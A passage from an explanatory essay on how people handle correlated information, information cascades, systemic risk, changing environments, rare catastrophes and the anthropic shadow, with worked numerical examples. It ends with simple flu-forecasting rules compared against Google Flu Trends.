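Someone who ignores the overlap and averages the four numbers gets about 9.9, because the first computer's estimate then has a weight of five eighths instead of a quarter. The median guess was 9.2 in the group with overlapping numbers and 7.95 in the group with independent ones. People combined independent estimates almost perfectly, but when the numbers overlapped, their median guess was most of the way from the correct answer to 9.9. The two groups' guesses differed in the predicted direction in all ten rounds.

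Double-counting makes guesses vary more, but it doesn't make them too high or too low on average, because the first computer is as likely to err in one direction as in the other. A person who ignores the overlap completely has a typical error about a third larger than necessary, yet she feels as sure as if she had four separate sources.

Tripling the largest possible payment, from €10 to €30, made no difference. Enke and Zimmermann first took this as a sign that many people don't understand correlation, but the appendix to the published version suggests that attention matters more. On a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 ignores the overlap entirely, the median participant scored 0.68 in the main experiment but 0.00 in a simpler one. They propose that people are less likely to notice double-counting as the number of messages grows. This isn't very reassuring, because anyone who follows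 the news receives far more than four messages.

Trading didn't correct the double-counting either. In another experiment, 288 people traded assets whose value they had to estimate from the same kinds of numbers, and they learned the true value after each round. Prices were higher than the information justified when the shared source was too high, and lower when it was too low. Participants also double-counted when they read two newspaper articles about related forecasts of German economic growth.

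News organisations often rely on the same press agency, so readers can see the same report many times. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, shows mathematically that someone who owns several outlets could exploit this, even if readers judge each outlet's reliability correctly. The owner's influence grows with the number of outlets.

### Assets that fall together

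Correlation neglect affects how people spread their money as well as what they believe. In *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016) gave students in Berlin pairs of investment problems that looked different but offered the same possible results. In one problem, students divided their money between two assets, here called E and F. A random draw then picked one of four equally likely outcomes.

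| Payment in euros | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in E | 12 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| Everything in F | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Half in each | 12 | 18 | 18 | 24 |

All three choices pay €18 on average, but splitting the money evenly reduces the risk. The matching problem offered E and a second asset that was already half E and half F. A student who wanted the least risk should have put everything in the second asset. If she treated the two assets as unrelated, she would have put a third of her money in E to spread the risk. She would then have received €12, €16, €20 or €24, which varies more than the second asset alone and pays no more on average.

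Only one of the 146 students chose equivalent investments in all four pairs of problems, and most of the others didn't do so in any. Eyster and Weizsäcker found that the single rule that best described everyone ignored correlation completely. Many students also leaned towards dividing their money equally, which also ignores correlation. In a separate task, more than three quarters put money into an asset even though a combination of two others would have paid more whatever happened.

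These students read the payments in a table, but people account for correlation better when they see outcomes one at a time. Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer, in *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*, found that investors ignored correlation when they read the probabilities but took it into account when they sampled the returns. In an experiment in *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018), people valued a lottery after watching its results alongside those of another lottery, and they showed no sign of the correlation neglect the experiment was designed to detect.

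Experience teaches people less about rare extremes than about ordinary events. In *The Perception of Dependence, Investment Decisions, and Stock Prices*, Ungeheuer and Weber (2017) showed 94 people 100 years of returns on two invented stocks. In one version, the stocks moved in opposite directions in the 90 ordinary years and in the same direction in the ten extreme ones. The other version reversed this.

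Participants could tell whether the stocks usually moved together, but only 16 of the 94 correctly answered at least three of the four questions about the extreme years. Another 18 got at least three of the four backwards, apparently because they assumed that extreme years were like ordinary ones. Ungeheuer and Weber conclude that people count how often two stocks move together and pay little attention to how far they move.

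This affected how they invested. The second stock paid less on average, so the only reason to buy it was to reduce risk. Participants who didn't understand the extremes bought more of it in the version where both stocks crashed at the same time. They put in an average of €4,179 out of €10,000 in that version, where the stocks moved apart in ordinary years, and €3,619 in the version where the stocks moved together in ordinary years.

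Counting past cases is reasonable if two things are connected in the same way in good times and bad, but it fails if the connection appears only in a crisis. A family might have one income from a hotel and another from a building firm. The two businesses may have their good and bad months at different times for years, but the family could still lose both incomes when an earthquake hits the town.

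### Expecting disturbances to fade

People tend to assume that a disturbance weakens as it spreads. In *The dissipation effect*, White (1999) asked people how a change in the population of one species would affect the others in a food web (a network of which species eat which). They expected smaller changes in species further from the original disturbance. They did so with or without a diagram of the web, and whether they judged the effects after one year or ten. In other experiments, White ruled out that people were simply less confident about distant species. He warned that the assumption could lead people to harm the environment without meaning to.

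The assumption often works. A shout is fainter further away, and a late bus on one route barely affects passengers across town. Müller (2026) argues in *Treating symptoms or root causes* that we should also expect less from distant causes because a causal chain can break at any link. If each of four steps has an 80 percent chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance that all four happen is 41 percent. Müller notes that such shortcuts seldom cause problems in everyday life, but that people need a better understanding of causes when they have to fix something that has gone wrong.

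People also expect a cause to affect each thing less when it affects many things. Stephan, Engelmann and Waldmann (2023) compare this to fluid dividing among pipes. Heat from a radiator and a fixed sum of money do divide this way, but an infection doesn't. Someone with influenza doesn't become less likely to infect each person they meet just because they meet ten people instead of two.

A disturbance can also weaken along every path while its total effect grows. Suppose a factory that makes a component shuts down. Each of its three customers loses half as much output as the factory did, and each of them disrupts three more firms in the same way. If no firm appears twice, the total effect d steps away, compared with the original loss, is

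(number of firms each one disrupts × share of the loss passed to each)^d = (3 × ½)^d

Four steps away, each affected firm loses only a sixteenth as much as the factory, but there are 81 of these firms, and together they lose about five times as much as the factory. If each firm passed a quarter of its loss to each customer instead of half, the total four steps away would be about a third of the factory's loss. A manager who traced a single chain of customers would see the losses shrink in both cases and could easily miss the difference in the totals.

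Food webs have many such paths. According to *Indirect Energy Flows in Niche Model Food Webs*, each indirect path carries little energy, but there are enough of them to make up for this, and indirect flows matter more in larger webs. Washington University in St. Louis' *Foundational concept of ecology tested by experiment* describes an experiment in which a disturbance passed through four levels of a food web and crossed from one ecosystem into another.

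Scientific American's *Ecosystems on the Brink* reports a case in which the effects also lasted. Researchers added largemouth bass to Peter Lake in several batches, two of them of only 15 fish. By the summer of 2010 the bass had eaten most of the small fish. The water fleas those small fish used to eat then multiplied and grazed on the algae, which made the water clearer. Two years later the lake was still in its new state.

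People can follow such a chain. Nyhout, Sweatman and Ganea (2023), in *Children's hypothetical reasoning about complex and dynamic systems*, taught children about invented animals, such as nirks that eat mingos and mingos that eat palas, then asked what would happen if one of them disappeared. Seven-year-olds were mostly right even about animals two steps away, though five-year-olds did no better than chance. But the children only had to say whether there would be more, fewer or the same number of animals. Someone can correctly predict that nirks will decline and still badly underestimate by how much.

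Explaining the causal chain helps only a little. Müller asked people to choose between treatments for problems with horses' hooves, and showed some participants diagrams of how each treatment worked. Detailed diagrams made people slightly less sceptical of treatments that dealt with a root cause several steps back, but they still preferred treatments that only removed the symptoms.

### When everyone copies

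Copying is often sensible because other people's choices reveal some of what they know. But a choice reveals little if the person who made it was also copying. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how even perfectly rational people can all make the same mistake by copying one another.

Suppose 1,000 farmers choose in turn between two kinds of seed, and only one kind will survive the season. Each farmer runs a private test that is right 70 percent of the time, and sees what earlier farmers planted but not their test results.

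1. The first farmer plants the seed her test favours.
2. The second farmer does the same if his test agrees with her choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, so he tosses a coin.
3. If the first two farmers planted the same seed, the third copies them whatever her own test shows. Their choices make that seed about 75 percent likely to be the right one. If her test points the other way, the probability falls only to 57 percent, so copying is still the better bet.

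The fourth farmer learns nothing from the third, who would have planted that seed regardless of her own information, so he faces the same decision she did. He copies too, as does everyone after him. This is an *information cascade*, in which people ignore their own information because of what others have done.

The probability that the first two farmers both choose the wrong seed is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195. For the right seed it is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595. In the remaining 21 percent of cases they choose differently, their choices cancel out, and the process starts again with the third farmer. The chance that the cascade eventually settles on the wrong seed is therefore

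0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 25 percent

Copying raises a farmer's chance of being right to about 75 percent, from 70 percent if she relies on her own test. If all 1,000 farmers followed their own tests, about 300 would lose their crop every time, and the other 700 could feed them. With copying, the average number who lose their crop falls to about 250, but the farmers' errors are no longer independent, so in a quarter of cases nearly everyone loses their crop.

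The farmers would do far better to share their test results. The majority result from 11 tests would be right 92 percent of the time, and the majority result from 101 would almost never be wrong. In the cascade, farmers use almost none of this information, because the outcome depends on the choices of the first few, however many others follow.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also point out that cascades are fragile. Farmers who understand how little information the cascade is based on are only 75 percent sure that it is right. If a public test that is right 80 percent of the time favoured the other seed, they would go back to relying on their own tests.

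Correlation neglect makes a cascade harder to stop. A farmer who sees ten others plant the same seed, and thinks each relied on a separate test, will be 99.98 percent sure they are right. Enke and Zimmermann cite a review of experiments by Kübler and Weizsäcker, which found that many people don't recognise when others are copying and so read too much into each earlier choice. Enke and Zimmermann also mention mixed results from a test of a similar idea in social networks, so it isn't clear how far this applies outside simple sequences of choices.

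### Safer banks, riskier banking

People can also create a common risk without copying one another if they all take the same sensible precaution. Suppose two banks can invest in two kinds of asset, and each bank can absorb a loss of €25 million. In any year, each kind of asset has a 10 percent chance of a moderate crash and a 1 percent chance of a severe one, independently of the other. A bank with all its money in one kind of asset loses €40 million if that kind has a moderate crash and €60 million if it has a severe one.

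If each bank holds a different kind of asset, each fails in 11 percent of years. If both banks split their money equally between the two kinds, a single moderate crash costs each bank only €20 million, so they survive. They fail only if either asset crashes severely or both assets crash moderately.

| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks hold half of each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 11% | 3.0% |
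| Chance that exactly one bank fails | 19.6% | 0% |
| Chance that both banks fail | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Diversification makes each bank much safer but more than doubles the chance that both fail together. With these numbers, holding different assets is better for society if a joint failure does more than about 11 times as much harm as a single one. A joint failure could be that harmful if, when only one bank fails, the other takes over its customers and keeps lending to local firms.

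Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) analyse this conflict in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, using a model with more banks and assets and with heavy-tailed losses. Each bank lowers its own risk by spreading its money widely, but the banks then hold similar investments and tend to fail together. Regulators can't detect this problem with a rule that assesses banks one at a time, however accurate the rule is. If the harm to society rises faster than the number of failures, regulators should want banks to diversify in different ways, even though some will be less safe as a result.

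The model leaves out much of what matters in a real crisis, including loans between banks and the panic that follows a failure. Both would make joint failures more likely. But regulators don't know in advance which assets will crash together, so they could force banks to give up some safety and still leave them with a common weakness.

*Globally networked risks and how to respond* (Helbing, 2013) extends the argument from banks to other interdependent systems, such as power grids and supply chains. Strong connections can make a network unstable even if every part works as intended and the people in charge are competent. Helbing recommends backup systems, more variety among the parts, and ways to cut connections before a failure spreads. For example, an electricity company can disconnect one region to save the rest of the grid.

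### When links absorb shocks

Connections can protect institutions from moderate losses but make large ones more damaging. Suppose ten banks can each absorb a loss of €10 million, and one of them loses €50 million. On its own, that bank would fail, but if the banks have agreed to share losses equally, each loses €5 million and they all survive. If the loss is €150 million, each bank's share is €15 million, and all ten fail instead of one.

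Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, found the same reversal in a more general model. Dense connections between banks make the system more stable when shocks are small, but spread the damage once shocks pass a certain size. People who have seen a network absorb many small shocks therefore have very little evidence about how a large one would affect it.

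Ecological models give a similarly mixed picture. *Weak Interactions and Instability Cascades* describes how weak links can steady a food web by drawing energy away from species whose numbers would otherwise rise and fall sharply. This protection can depend on a single rare species, and even light harvesting of that species can upset the whole web. *Dynamics analysis of disturbance propagation in ecosystem with proportional migration* models disturbances like infections, which don't take hold in species with enough resistance.

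The strength of the links between systems also matters. *Spatial complexity enhances predictability in food webs* presents a model in which animals migrate between several local food webs. Moderate migration made each web easier to predict, but the benefit disappeared when migration was so high that the webs behaved like a single one. Greater predictability doesn't necessarily mean less risk, since a collapse can also be predictable.

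The households with the shared fund could use links in this way if their danger is local. Suppose they live in 100 valleys, with 100 households in each, and every valley has a separate 1 percent chance of a ruinous flood each year. A fund for one valley would be useless, because all its members would need help at once. If each household paid €8,000 into a fund for all 100 valleys, it could compensate everyone in four flooded valleys, which would be enough in more than 99 years out of 100. The €8,000 is about three times what each household would pay if every household's risk were independent. The fund would fail if a disaster struck every valley in the same year, because no household would be left to pay for the others.

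## How people notice, or fail to notice, that a rule has stopped working

The households that share their flood losses will not learn that their fund is too small until a flood reaches every valley at once. With most rules, signs of trouble appear earlier, and people who notice them can switch to a different rule. Ecological rationality depends on this switching as much as on the rules, because each rule works only in environments that suit it.

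Hertwig and colleagues list features of an environment that affect how well simple rules work, such as how predictable outcomes are, how much cues overlap and how many past cases people can learn from. People don't go through such a list before everyday decisions like choosing a parking space, so they must have some easier way to match rules to situations.

### Learning which rule pays

One theory is that people compare the effort a rule takes with the accuracy they expect from it. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed in 2006 that they mostly learn from results instead. In their theory, *strategy selection learning*, a person has several rules, each with a score:

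chance of using a rule = its score / total of all the scores

new score = old score + latest payoff

When a person uses a rule, the payoff is added only to that rule's score. Suppose take-the-best starts with a score of 60 and weighing (adding up all the cues, each weighted by its validity) starts with 40. If she tries weighing once and earns 20, the scores are equal and she is now equally likely to use either rule. The higher the starting scores, the longer new payoffs take to change her preference.

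*The importance of learning when making inferences* (Rieskamp, 2008) tested the theory on data from an experiment by Ben Newell and colleagues. Participants chose the more profitable of two shares 180 times. They earned 7 pence for each correct choice and could buy up to six cues at a penny each. Someone who bought all six could make at most 1 penny, whereas guessing without any cues earned 3.5 pence on average. Participants could have worked out with a little arithmetic that they should buy very few cues. But Rieskamp estimates that they began with a slight preference for weighing, and that take-the-best described their choices better only after they gained experience. This looks more like learning than calculation, although 10 of the 24 participants seem to have preferred take-the-best from the start.

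### Keeping a rule after the payoffs change

In an experiment Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer published in 2006, 120 participants chose among three companies' shares 160 times, and each piece of information they looked up reduced their gain by 4 percent. For half of the participants, the payoffs changed after 80 choices so that a different rule earned more. The table gives Rieskamp's later analysis of the second 80 choices.

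| Better rule at first | Better rule later | Share using the better rule later |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | Take-the-best | 77% |
| Weighing | Weighing | 70% |
| Take-the-best | Weighing | 27% |
| Weighing | Take-the-best | 65% |

The 65 percent in the last row overstates the recovery, because about 42 percent of people had already used take-the-best in the first half, even though weighing paid more then. Compared with the first half, roughly 23 more people in 100 used take-the-best after it became the better rule, while only 6 more in 100 used weighing after the opposite change.

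Bröder and Schiffer's own analysis suggested that weighing the cues was the harder habit to break. It differs from Rieskamp's partly because it allowed for several ways of weighing the cues, while his allowed for only one, so it counted more people as weighers. It is therefore unclear which habit is stronger, but in both analyses many people kept a rule that no longer paid best. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) reports that most participants kept their old rule and that a hint about the change helped only marginally.

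They could have found the better rule if the task had been new to them. Bröder and Newell compared 11 groups that had no earlier routine and found that people used take-the-best more when its payoff was higher relative to weighing (a correlation of 0.83).

Strategy selection learning explains why past success makes people slow to abandon a rule that has stopped working. In this theory, people choose strategies in proportion to their accumulated scores. Suppose a woman has used take-the-best for so long that its score is 900, while weighing has a score of 100. Conditions then change, so that take-the-best earns nothing and weighing earns 10 points each time she uses it. She needs 80 successes with weighing to make the scores equal, but at first she tries it only one time in ten, so reaching that point will take her about 280 choices on average.

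Real participants adapted faster than the theory predicted, so Rieskamp tried a version in which old payoffs fade, with each score shrinking by about 7 percent per choice. Under this version, the woman would need only about 40 choices. It followed the groups' changing behaviour better than the original, but after a penalty for its extra complexity, it better explained the choices of only 30 of the 120 participants.

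Keeping a rule that has just failed can be sensible. *Has the World Changed?* points out that routines save effort and protect people from overreacting, and that it is often hard to tell whether an environment has really changed. Suppose a rule is right 80 percent of the time, and a change would cut this to 60 percent. Someone who drops the rule if it gets six or fewer of ten choices right will drop a working rule 12 percent of the time and keep a broken one 38 percent of the time. If they wait for 100 choices and drop the rule at 70 or fewer correct, both errors fall below 2 percent. But few people get to make 100 choices during an epidemic, and the outbreak would be many times larger by the time they did.

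### Finding a rule that nobody has tried

Strategy selection learning also assumes that the better rule is already among those a person considers, which may not be true in an unfamiliar situation. Hertwig and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, some matches and a box of thumbtacks, and asked them to fix the candle to a wall so that no wax would drip on the table below. The solution is to tack the box to the wall as a shelf, but participants often missed it because they saw the box as a container. Hertwig and colleagues add that such fixed ideas usually save time, since a person who needs to tighten a screw can reach for a screwdriver without considering every other tool.

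*Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2018) argues that finding a good set of rules may be far harder than using one. Simple rules need little computation, which their supporters count as an advantage over theories that require people to do impossibly long calculations. According to the paper, the impossible calculation may reappear in the process that is supposed to have fitted the rules to the environment, whether evolution, development or learning.

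In *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) set out the proof. They describe each situation by which cues are present and which actions would be satisfactory. A person has a limited set of simple rules and a further rule that chooses among them. The set's ecological rationality is the share of situations in which it leads to a satisfactory action. The problem is to find a set that reaches some minimum share.

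Rich and colleagues show that a quick general method for finding good sets of rules would also solve problems for which nobody knows a quick method. With 40 possible cues and 10 actions, there are about 6 × 10⁸⁶ possible sets of rules, more than there are particles in the universe, but the number of possibilities alone doesn't make a search hopeless. A pack of 60 numbered cards has about 10⁸² possible orders, and anyone can sort it in a few minutes.

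One of these problems is like placing a limited number of fire stations so that every village either has one or borders a village that does. In the proof, villages stand for situations and possible sites stand for cues. Computer scientists call such problems *NP-hard*, and nearly all of them believe no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. At 1,000 steps a second, a problem of size 60 takes 3.6 seconds if the method uses 60² steps, but about 36 million years if it uses 2⁶⁰.

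Rich and colleagues also prove that repairing a set of rules is NP-hard. This holds even if the old set worked, a good new one exists, and only one cue, situation or action has changed. A small change in the environment can require changes throughout the set, so someone who improves one rule at a time may get stuck with a bad set.

The result is about the worst cases among all possible environments, and people may live in easier ones. Rich and colleagues accept this, but reply that the theory must then specify what makes an environment easy. They also consider whether humans just got lucky. That might explain one good set of rules, but environments keep changing, so people would have to be lucky repeatedly.

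*Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox*, a master's thesis (Sweers, 2015), finds that the search becomes manageable if there are few possible actions and either few cues or many cues that fall into a few groups whose members always agree. Limiting only the number and length of the rules isn't enough. As an example of such a group, if dark clouds, falling air pressure and low-flying swallows always appeared together, a person could treat them as one cue. Real cues seldom agree perfectly, and unusual conditions can separate cues that normally go together. Smoke from a wildfire, for instance, can darken the sky without a fall in air pressure.

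This is a reason not to assume that evolution or learning will make a rule fit its environment again after the environment changes. It doesn't show that people lack good rules, since many simple rules work well.

### Lessons from the wrong setting

Early in the twentieth century, a doctor in a New York hospital was known for diagnosing typhoid by feeling patients' tongues before other symptoms appeared. His predictions were always right, but he was also carrying typhoid from one patient to the next on his hands. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, use this story to show that experience can strengthen a false belief.

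They call a learning environment *kind* if the setting in which a person learns something matches the one in which she applies it, except for random error, and *wicked* if the two differ systematically. Their main example is a manager who has learned from past employees how well a test predicts performance, and now uses the test to choose new ones.

| How the settings compare | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|
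| They match | Scores predict performance perfectly | Kind |
| They match apart from random error | Scores predict performance roughly | Kind |
| Cases are missing from the learning setting | The firm rejected everyone with a low score, so the manager never saw how they would have done | Wicked |
| Some learned cases no longer occur | The strongest candidates have stopped applying, and the manager doesn't know | Wicked |
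| They overlap, but something distorted the lesson | High scorers got the best mentors, which improved their performance | Wicked |
| They have nothing in common | The manager judges by looks, which are unrelated to performance | Wicked |

More experience corrects random error, but in a wicked environment it may only make people surer of the wrong lesson. The doctor became more confident with each patient he infected. People usually assume that the setting where they learned a rule matches the one where they apply it, partly because this is simple and partly because, as Hogarth and colleagues note, it isn't clear how to correct for unseen cases. A changing environment can still be kind if the change follows a pattern people can learn, such as the seasons.

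People's choices can also keep them from getting the evidence they need. Hogarth and colleagues describe the *hot stove effect*, in which someone avoids an option after a bad experience and so never finds out whether that experience was typical. Suppose a new safety procedure works better than the old one on 70 days out of 100, and 1,000 managers each try it for a day. About 300 will have a bad day, and if they all give up the procedure, none of them will learn that it usually works better. The 700 or so who continue will have bad days too, but they will also see many good ones.

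Rare disasters usually mislead people in the opposite direction. People haven't experienced the bad outcome, so they keep doing something they should have given up.

### Near misses and levees

A *near miss* is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by chance, did not. Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in 2012 that people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that didn't happen, but were more inclined to take precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Their studies included decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling.

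Suppose a ferry sails with its bow door unsecured on 5 percent of voyages and has a 5 percent chance of capsizing each time. In the first 200 voyages, the door is unsecured ten times. The ferry has a 60 percent chance of surviving all ten, and if it does, the captain may conclude that the door doesn't matter much.

If an unsecured door sank the ferry half the time, he would almost certainly have found out by now. But ten safe voyages barely help him tell a 5 percent danger from none at all. He can use them to estimate how often the crew forgets the door, which is 5 percent of the time. Multiplying that by an engineer's estimate of the danger, also 5 percent, gives an average of one capsizing in 400 voyages. If the ferry makes 1,000 voyages a year, it has a 92 percent chance of capsizing within a year.

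Near misses can therefore show that a rule is failing long before the first disaster, but only if people record them as failures. In terms of strategy selection learning, the captain counts them as successes, because the little time saved on each safe voyage with the door unsecured adds to the score of the careless rule.

Levees remove even these warnings. Suppose a town has a 10 percent chance each year of a small flood that does €1 million of damage, and a 1 percent chance of a large one that does €20 million. The average damage is €300,000 a year. The town then builds a levee that stops every small flood but no large one. Because the land now seems safe, the town's population triples, and a large flood would do €60 million of damage. Floods are now about eleven times rarer, but average damage has doubled to €600,000 a year.

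The levee works as its builders intended, but it stops the small floods from which residents used to learn which streets lie low and which cellars fill first. In Hogarth and colleagues' terms, the learning setting no longer includes cases that residents will need in a large flood. A newcomer could well live there for 50 years without seeing a flood, and might reasonably take those years as evidence that the town was safe.

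### When the first failure is the last

When a ferry capsizes and people die, other companies are still there to learn from the accident and can fit warning lights to their own bow doors. Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for *existential risks*, which would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He added that people's intuitions about risk come from experience with dangers such as wild animals, wars and epidemics, none of which ended humanity's future.

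Suppose a civilisation follows a rule that earns 10 points a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of destroying everyone. The civilisation has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, and if it does, the rule's score will have risen by 1,000 points without a loss. Anyone judging the rule will see only gains, because nobody would survive to record the loss.

Bostrom argues that people cannot learn from the catastrophe itself, but they can still learn from theory, near misses and smaller failures of the same kind. How much they learn from a smaller failure depends on how closely it resembles the large one. People can learn a lot about seals and procedures from a contained laboratory leak, for example, but much less about how a government would cope with a pandemic.

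Jonathan Wiener, an American law professor, asked in 2016 why societies neglect the risk of rare global catastrophes. He called the problem the "tragedy of the uncommons". In the better-known tragedy of the commons, people overuse something they share, such as a fishery. The losses are visible and repeated, so communities can learn to cooperate. They don't get this practice with rare global catastrophes.

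Wiener gives three main reasons for the neglect of catastrophic risks. People can't easily recall or imagine an event that has never happened, and they become numb to very large numbers of victims. The law also does too little to deter people from creating these risks, because a catastrophe might destroy the courts along with the people who could have sued, and the harm would far exceed what anyone could pay.

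Deterrence is weak even when everyone judges the risk correctly. Suppose a company worth €1 billion has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing €1,000 billion of damage. The expected damage is €1 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is €1 million a year. Society would benefit greatly from a safety measure that removed the danger for €10 million a year, but the measure would cost the company ten times its own expected loss.

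The psychological reasons apply less widely. For example, millions of people feared nuclear war without having experienced one, perhaps because pictures of Hiroshima and of weapons tests made it easy to imagine. Wiener thinks the best argument for precautions is the inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty. He also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe could raise the risk of another, so precautions need careful analysis too.

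### What survivors can find in the record

Scientists can count some past catastrophes by the traces they left, such as craters and layers of volcanic ash. But nobody can find a catastrophe in their own planet's past that would have prevented them from existing. This is an *observation selection effect*, in which the conditions needed for someone to observe something affect what they see. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2010 that this effect leads people to underestimate risks when they rely on the historical record. They called the missing part of the record the "anthropic shadow".

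In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens with probability P, and observers survive or still evolve afterwards with probability Q. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, observers exist for certain. The probability that observers will find the catastrophe in their past is then

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. Of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have the catastrophe, and 50 of those still end up with observers. The other 500 all have observers. Of the 550 planets with observers, 50, or about 9 percent, have had the catastrophe. Observers who took this share as the true probability would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5.

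The effect is strongest for the most destructive events. If Q were 0.01, only about 1 percent of the planets with observers would have the catastrophe in their past, and if Q were zero, none would. If Q were 1, as it nearly is for minor eruptions, the share would be the true 50 percent and the record would not need this correction.

The arithmetic is sound, but critics dispute what follows from it. The philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that the anthropic shadow biases estimates of risk in the way that survivorship bias does. The main question is whether observers should count their own existence as evidence. Observers are less likely to exist if a catastrophe is likely and usually fatal, so their existence is a reason to think the danger is lower.

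To see how this could cancel the bias, suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets, where P is 0.5, and 1,000 safer ones, where P is 0.1. Q is 0.1 on both.

| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| Observers, no catastrophe in the record | 500 | 900 |
| Observers, catastrophe in the record | 50 | 10 |
| No observers | 450 | 90 |

Observers who find no catastrophe in their record could be on any of 1,400 planets, 500 of them dangerous, so they should put the chance that theirs is dangerous at 36 percent. Someone unaware of observation selection would get the same answer by comparing the chances of no catastrophe, which are 0.5 on a dangerous planet and 0.9 on a safe one. Correcting for observation selection matters only to observers who assume they were bound to exist. They would compare 500/550 with 900/910 and put the chance at 48 percent, so they would learn almost nothing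 from the clean record.

Defenders of the correction can reply that nobody could have observed their own absence, so their existence isn't informative. A thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie casts doubt on this reply. A prisoner faces fifty expert marksmen, who all fire and miss. He could never have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they had missed on purpose.

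The case is harder if the planets are either all dangerous or all safer and the observers don't know which. There would be some observers either way, but more if the planets were safer. People who study probability disagree about whether the observers should therefore favour the safer possibility. Those who say yes get 36 percent, and some of those who say no get 48 percent.

Either way, one clean record is weak evidence of safety, since the chance of danger started at 50 percent. Better evidence can come from places where the event would have left a trace without killing the observers. For example, craters on the Moon last for billions of years, and an asteroid that strikes the Moon harms no one on Earth.

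## Rules and methods that hold up in unusual conditions

When a forecast fails, forecasters often respond by gathering more data and building a more complex model. Google did this with Google Flu Trends, a service that used searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors was for flu. The first version combined 45 variables chosen from 50 million search queries. It missed the swine flu of 2009, which spread in summer when flu is normally rare, so the engineers raised the number of variables to about 160. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Google revised the service twice more and closed it in 2015.

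### Forecasting flu from the latest figure

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that uses a single number. The rule predicts that flu's share of doctor visits this week will be the same as in the latest official report, which covers the week before. Between March 2007 and August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. The rule was also closer in most weeks in each of the country's ten regions.

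The researchers calculated these errors from the final official figures, which include late reports that forecasters wouldn't have had at the time. They therefore repeated the test with the figures as first published, for the weeks where those were available.

| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Average error (% of the true figure) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest figure | 0.27 | 13% |
| Regression on the latest figure | 0.24 | 12% |
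| Google Flu Trends | 0.42 | 20% |
| Always predicting zero | 1.94 | 100% |

On these more realistic data, a small regression did slightly better than repeating the latest figure. The test is therefore stronger evidence for using recent official data than for doing no calculation. Old data were much less useful. A rule that repeated the figure from a year earlier had an average error of 0.73 points and missed the swine flu.

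The test treated the official figures and the searches as alternatives, although Google's developers had proposed the service as a supplement to official reports. The searches contained useful information but needed regular correction. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, used recent official figures to correct Google's estimates, which cut the average squared error by 44 percent overall and by 80 percent in 2012–13, Google's worst season. Adding the corrected estimates to the official data also improved forecasts for one to four weeks ahead in all but two regions. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that adding Google's data to past flu levels reduced the average error by 16 to 53 percent, depending on how much past data the model learned from.

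### Sudden shifts and steady growth

Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, argues that the latest-figure rule succeeded because it adapts quickly, not because it is simple. A constant forecast is even simpler, but it is useless once the level of flu changes.

Suppose flu has accounted for 2 percent of visits for months, then jumps to 5 percent and stays there. A forecaster who repeats the latest weekly figure is wrong by 3 points in the first week and correct after that. One who averages the last ten weeks is wrong by 3 points, then 2.7, then 2.4, and needs ten weeks to catch up, with errors that add up to 16.5 points.

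Forecasts that adapt quickly are less accurate when nothing has changed. Castle points out that repeating the latest figure doubles the variance of the random error, because the forecast includes last week's noise and misses this week's. If weekly figures vary around a steady level with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the forecast errors have a standard deviation of about 0.42 with the latest figure and 0.31 with the ten-week average.

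Castle also warns that the rule "cannot hope to forecast" while an epidemic is growing exponentially. If cases double each week, next week's number is twice this week's, so a forecast that repeats this week's figure always gives half the true number, even if it is updated every week. For two weeks ahead it gives a quarter, and for four weeks ahead a sixteenth.

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, tested rules that include the latest trend:

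forecast = latest figure + a × (latest figure − previous figure)

If a is 0, the rule is the same as the original, and if a is 1, it predicts that the last rise will repeat in full. Values in between add only part of that rise. On the flu data, the average error was between 0.172 and 0.198 points for every value of a from 0 to 1, so including the trend helped only a little.

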